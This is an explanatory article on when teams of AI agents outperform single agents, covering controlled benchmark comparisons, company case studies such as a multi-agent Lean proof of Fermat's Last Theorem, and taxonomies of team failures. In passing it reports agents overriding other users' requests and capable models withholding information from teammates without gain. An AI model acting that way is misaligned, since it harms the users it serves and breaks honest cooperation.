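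A checker that runs as a separate agent is not necessarily independent. Suppose the main agent has missed the "Next page" button and written that the second page contains nothing new. A fork of the main agent inherits that sentence along with the screenshots and may accept it. A checker with a fresh context doesn't inherit the sentence, but it has to read the rows on the billing site itself, because it can't check the finished list of four invoices without something to compare it with.

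Even then, the two agents may share weaknesses if they run on the same model. Suppose the first agent produces an incomplete list in 10% of runs, and a checker that repeats the work fails equally often. If their errors are unrelated, both fail together in 1% of runs. If the checker repeats the first agent's mistake half the time, for example because the same image encoder blurs the small "of 31", both fail together in 5% of runs. The builder can reduce the overlap by giving the checker a different model, or the accessibility tree instead of the screenshot. The checker should also make its own list from the site before it sees the first agent's.

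## When several agents do better than one

Builders give four main reasons for using several agents. The agents can work in parallel, each subtask gets its own context window, each agent can have a model and permissions suited to its job, and an agent may be more likely to notice another agent's mistake than its own.

The main argument against using several agents is that every handoff loses context. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gave an example in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) in which two subagents build parts of a Flappy Bird clone. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario, and the other makes a bird that doesn't match it. Each subagent had to guess at things the task message left open, and neither knew what the other had guessed. Graham Neubig of OpenHands had already argued in *Don't sleep on single-agent systems* (2024) for keeping the whole job in one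 context, with a strong model and good general-purpose tools.

### The same tasks with one agent and with a team

Kim and colleagues tested these arguments in a controlled comparison, published in December 2025 and expanded in April 2026. They combined nine models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work: a single agent and the independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid teams. They tested 260 of the 270 combinations, because Anthropic had retired one model before they ran the last two benchmarks. Most teams had three workers. All the systems used the same prompts and tools and had matched computing budgets.

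The table shows the single agent's average success rate across the models and how much each kind of team changed it. The changes are relative, so +80.8% on Finance Agent means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. A dash marks a value that the paper gives only in a chart.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
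| BrowseComp-Plus (research across websites) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% | – |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

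Across all benchmarks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%, but individual results varied hugely. The two extremes are easy to explain from the logs. Financial questions often split into independent parts. One agent read company filings, another looked at news and regulation, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources one at a time and ran out of rounds before covering them.

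In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns. It looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although the lookup is instant and every agent can see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages used up budget that the team needed for reasoning.

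Results in the middle of the table are less certain because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The hybrid teams' drop on SWE-bench, from 52.2% to 51.1%, is a difference of fewer than two of 160 attempts.

### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues report that extra agents start to lower performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A strong single agent leaves little room for improvement, but messages between agents still add overhead.

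The figure comes from an equation fitted to all 260 results. One term, with a coefficient of 0.040, gives the effect of adding agents. Another, with a coefficient of −0.236, gives the change in that effect as the single agent's score rises. The two cancel out when the single agent scores 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a success rate of about 45%.

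That threshold is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true crossover point could be well above or below 45%. Results from the same benchmark also resemble one another, so 260 results from six benchmarks contain less evidence than 260 unrelated ones. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the −0.236 term rose from 0.004 to 0.105. The finding that teams do well on tasks where a single agent does well still held. They take this as confirming the rule, but it doesn't show that teams stop helping above a threshold.

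Finance Agent had a low single-agent score and its tasks divide easily, while PlanCraft had a higher score and its tasks have to be done in order, so either difference could explain the contrast in their results. The other rows suggest that both matter. On Terminal-Bench the single agent scored well below 45%, yet centralised teams did worse. On Workbench it scored well above 45%, yet decentralised teams did slightly better.

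The rule of thumb still correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. It gives builders a good reason to measure a single agent before designing a team.

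### How well the equation predicts

The full equation has 20 parameters, including the model's general ability, the number of tools and measures of how much the agents communicate. To test it, Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted it to four fifths of the results and predicted the rest. The predictions accounted for about 37% of the variation (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). An equation that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the measures of coordination barely improved the predictions.

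The same equation picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the held-out combinations, compared with 20% for guessing. The choice can be right even when the predictions are inaccurate, because it depends only on how the arrangements rank. If the equation predicts 30% for a single agent and 40% for a team, and the true values are 50% and 60%, the team is still the correct choice.

The 87% applies to benchmarks already used to fit the equation. Kim and colleagues also tested the equation on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best for all three, with 56% success. The hybrid teams reached 39% to 44%, and a centralised or decentralised team was best every time. The best team beat the single agent for every model, by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 14 for each Gemini model. The general finding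 about when teams help therefore held up better on the new models than the equation's choice of team.

### What an equal budget leaves out

Matching the token budgets isolates the effect of dividing the work, since a team that uses more tokens might win for that reason alone. However, the budgets in this study were small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, or about 2% of a 200,000-token context window. No agent came close to filling its window, so the experiment couldn't show the benefit of giving each subtask its own window. The scores also don't measure how soon a team finishes.

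Communication also looks more burdensome when budgets are small. A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues extrapolate to about 157 turns for ten agents and conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents. This limit would rise if the budget grew with the team.

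It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents (46.3% against 46.6%) but had only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, so they must have used about three times as many tokens. The budget matching apparently covered only part of that use.

### Teams that spend more

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Anthropic's research feature, which does not hold the budget constant. A lead agent plans the research and starts subagents, which search in parallel and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. The subagents divided up the companies and the system found the answer, while the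 single agent searched one company at a time and failed.

The best teams in Kim and colleagues' study gained only 9.2% on BrowseComp-Plus, which involves similar work. Token use probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic reports that its single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a public test of web research.

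Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from the extra tokens. The team can still be useful, because a single agent can't easily use four times as many tokens on one question without filling its context window. But a fair test of whether dividing the work helps would give the single agent the same token budget and a good way to summarise its history.

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared teams of agents with the same number of agents working alone, counting only the best result from the lone agents. The teams had no leader or roles, and their agents shared findings in a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents. The advantage grew with team size, though even the largest teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved only about 8% of the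 tasks.

Some gains were on open-ended problems. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with about 99% accuracy. Together they got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four working alone and 2,461 for the best human solution. When one agent finds a trick in a problem like this, the others can build on it immediately. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when the budget is small or when agents have no clear measure of progress. The first condition fits Kim and colleagues' results. The second applies to much office work, where agents have no measure like a byte count for comparing their ideas.

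### A thousand agents on one proof

Mathematical proof gives agents an unusually clear measure of progress. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete proof of it that a computer can check, written in the programming language Lean. One researcher directed dozens of agents, which produced about six billion output tokens and 13 million lines of code in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* puts the cost of the tokens at $300,000, based on the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, a comparable model.

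The first attempts made progress but failed when the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Adding agents didn't fix this, but a platform called Prove2Me did. According to DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, the platform keeps every statement in a single tree. Each statement links to the smaller statements from which it follows, so an agent can look up which pieces nobody has proved yet. The platform also keeps each statement and its proof in separate files, so hundreds of proofs can proceed without two agents editing the same text.

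*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later attempt by Anthropic in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. They used a third as many output tokens as the earlier attempt and wrote a proof one seventh as long. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database, and the only encouragement was 19 automatic reminders to the lead of how much time remained.

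The two runs differed in more than team size. The second team had a newer model, 47 lemmas from the first proof, and a list of 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were intermediate milestones. Hardware also mattered. When Anthropic put 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. In the successful run, each agent had its own virtual machine.

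No single agent has attempted the same task, but the case for doing it in parallel is strong. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, one agent would need about 230 days just to write two billion tokens.

Handoffs also lose very little information in this kind of work. An agent that proves a lemma passes on an exact statement, and Lean checks the proof. The next agent can use the lemma without knowing how it was proved or trusting the agent that proved it. A report such as "no other unpaid invoices" is neither exact nor checked in this way. The agents also had a plan to work from. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), a blog post by a mathematician who had been formalising the theorem himself, the agents in the first run followed a published account of the proof from 1995. They still had to fill in thousands of steps, but they didn't have to work out the overall argument.

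Most tasks are harder to divide. In software, tests can do some of the checker's work, and good organisation then lowers the cost. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) reports that Cursor had an old and a new version of its agent swarm build the database program SQLite from scratch. The better-coordinated version reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

### Specialists and team size

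There is less evidence for specialisation. Kim and colleagues gave all their agents the same tools, so they couldn't test specialists with different tools, but they did mix strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. In decentralised teams, mixing raised scores by 2 points, which Kim and colleagues attribute mostly to the stronger members.

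Centralised teams that mixed a strong and a weak model did better when the strong model was used for the workers. GPT-5 workers under a GPT-5 nano orchestrator got 21% right, and the reverse got 19%. For Claude models the figures were 42% and 37%, and for Gemini 23% and 18%. These gaps are small, but they all favour the opposite of the arrangement in Anthropic's research system, where the stronger model leads. Anthropic's choice may still make sense for cost, because a lead agent makes fewer calls than its subagents together.

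In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) asked how large a team of specialists should be. The title refers to a book in which Frederick Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late software project can make it later. The researchers had agents with roles such as product manager, architect and engineer build eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Teams ranged from 1 to 32 agents, all running on a Kimi K2 model.

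Tokens per agent fell as the team grew, to a minimum at about eight agents, then rose. Wu and colleagues call eight the empirical optimum, but tokens per agent is an odd measure to optimise. If one agent builds an application with 10,000 tokens and eight agents build the same one with 5,000 each, the team is twice as efficient by this measure, although it used 40,000 tokens in total. In the experiment, total use rose with every increase in team size. This part of the study also didn't measure the quality of the applications, so it can't show that eight agents are better than one.

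Wu and colleagues then compared their own design, in which a coordinator directs specialists who have limited contact with each other, with two existing systems on five applications. Their design completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, but used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. Against Claude Code, the single-agent baseline, it completed 85.7% compared with 82.0%, used about as many tokens and took 34% longer. A difference of under four points on five applications is weak evidence that either system is better. One of the token counts is also implausible, since both systems are reported to have written over 800 lines of code with 1,174 tokens. The gap between the two multi-agent designs shows that how a team divides its work can matter a lot, but Wu and colleagues' design completed only slightly more functions than a good single agent.

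### Do teams catch errors or spread them?

The most quoted result from Kim and colleagues' study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The factors for decentralised and hybrid teams were 7.8 and 5.1. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from the logs to measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team could fail at most 1.9 times as often.

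They also define a plain ratio of failure rates. Their averages give

```
independent teams: (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18
centralised teams: (1 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.01
```

so independent teams failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and centralised teams about equally often. The ranking supports the argument for checking, since teams in which somebody reviews the results did better than teams in which nobody does. But the independent teams were a weak opponent, because they took no vote on the final answer, a step most builders would add.

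Checking reduced some mistakes. The rate of errors in which an agent ignored something it had already established was 15.8% to 25.2% in single-agent runs and 8.3% with an orchestrator. Teams also made errors that single agents can't, such as two agents misreading each other's messages. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones, where the orchestrator and the workers could give conflicting directions. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the final success rates.

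Cemri, Pan and colleagues had classified team failures in more detail in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). Their list, MAST, has 14 types in three groups. Human labellers using it agreed closely, with a score of 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

- **Specification.** An agent ignores part of its task or role, repeats steps, or doesn't recognise when to stop. For example, the agent at one billing site lists every unpaid invoice, although its instructions set a limit of €500.
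- **Misalignment between agents.** One agent withholds a fact that another needs, ignores what another has reported, or guesses instead of asking. The agent for site B might find out that its amounts are in pounds and not mention it.
- **Verification.** The team stops too early, or its check is missing, incomplete or wrong. A checker might confirm that all the amounts are over €500 without counting the rows.

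A single agent can also ignore an instruction or stop too early, so only some of these failures come from having a team. The list still helps in deciding what to fix. For example, a better task message may prevent specification failures, but using a stronger model as the checker would not help if the checker never received a fact it needed.

To fix a multi-agent system, a builder first has to find the agent responsible for the failure, which is difficult. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). People marked the decisive error in each log, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The researchers then asked language models to find that error. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%. Models found the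 agent more often when given the whole log at once, and the step more often when they went through the log step by step.

Models have improved much since then, but part of the difficulty remains, because several agents can contribute to one failure, just as the parts of a single agent can. The definition attributes the failure to whichever agent erred first, although the easiest fix might be to change the orchestrator's instructions.

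### Agents as tools and agents as colleagues

How agents relate to one another also affects how much they lose at handoffs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tool calls, with a clear request and a clear result. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. This favours designs in which a subagent does one bounded job and reports back. It may also help explain why, in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), two coding models did worse together than one did alone.

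Agents sometimes fail to share information even when sharing it would not disadvantage them. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, agents were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%, so a more capable model does not always work better in a group. To find out why, the researchers replaced one side of the communication with a program that always behaved correctly. They found that several capable models were withholding information although they gained nothing by it. A small reward for sharing helped these models, and a fixed protocol for messages roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked skill instead.

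The problem grows when the agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes four simulated settings in which several users share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Teams stalled as they grew, and some agents overrode other users' requests. The remedies depended on the setting. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped with the shared budget. For food orders, software that blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages rescued more failed orders than retrying did.

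Colleagues can't always share one agent, since they may belong to different companies or want to keep information from each other. In that case they need several agents, and the builder can only choose how those agents coordinate.

### Why company cases and controlled trials differ

Company reports tend to make teams look better than controlled trials do, and several differences between the two could explain this. A trial holds the budget constant, while a company can spend four times as much if the answer is worth it. Kim and colleagues also used the same prompts for every model and arrangement, which is fair but leaves each team less well adjusted than a product that engineers have improved for months. Anthropic's Fermat team succeeded only after the company found a new way to organise the work, so a trial of only the first version would have recorded a failure.

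The tasks differ as well. Companies build teams for work that they expect to divide well, and they are more likely to write about the successes. The trials included PlanCraft, where almost nobody would use a team in practice. A trial with 4,800 tokens per attempt also does not resemble a project that takes billions. A project that large does not fit in a single context window, so the choice is between several agents and one agent that keeps summarising its earlier work.

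Company cases rarely include the comparison that would measure the team's contribution. Anthropic compared its research system with a single agent, but did not give that agent the same number of tokens. The Fermat proof has no single-agent run to compare against. The runs show that large teams can do such work, and calculations based on writing speed show that one agent would take far longer, but neither shows whether 1,000 agents were better than 100.

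A builder can run the missing comparison on a small scale. For the four billing sites, the builder would give one agent the same total budget as the team, time it as it visits the sites in turn, and count how many invoices each version misses. If the single agent is nearly as accurate, the team is worth its extra cost only when the user is in a hurry.
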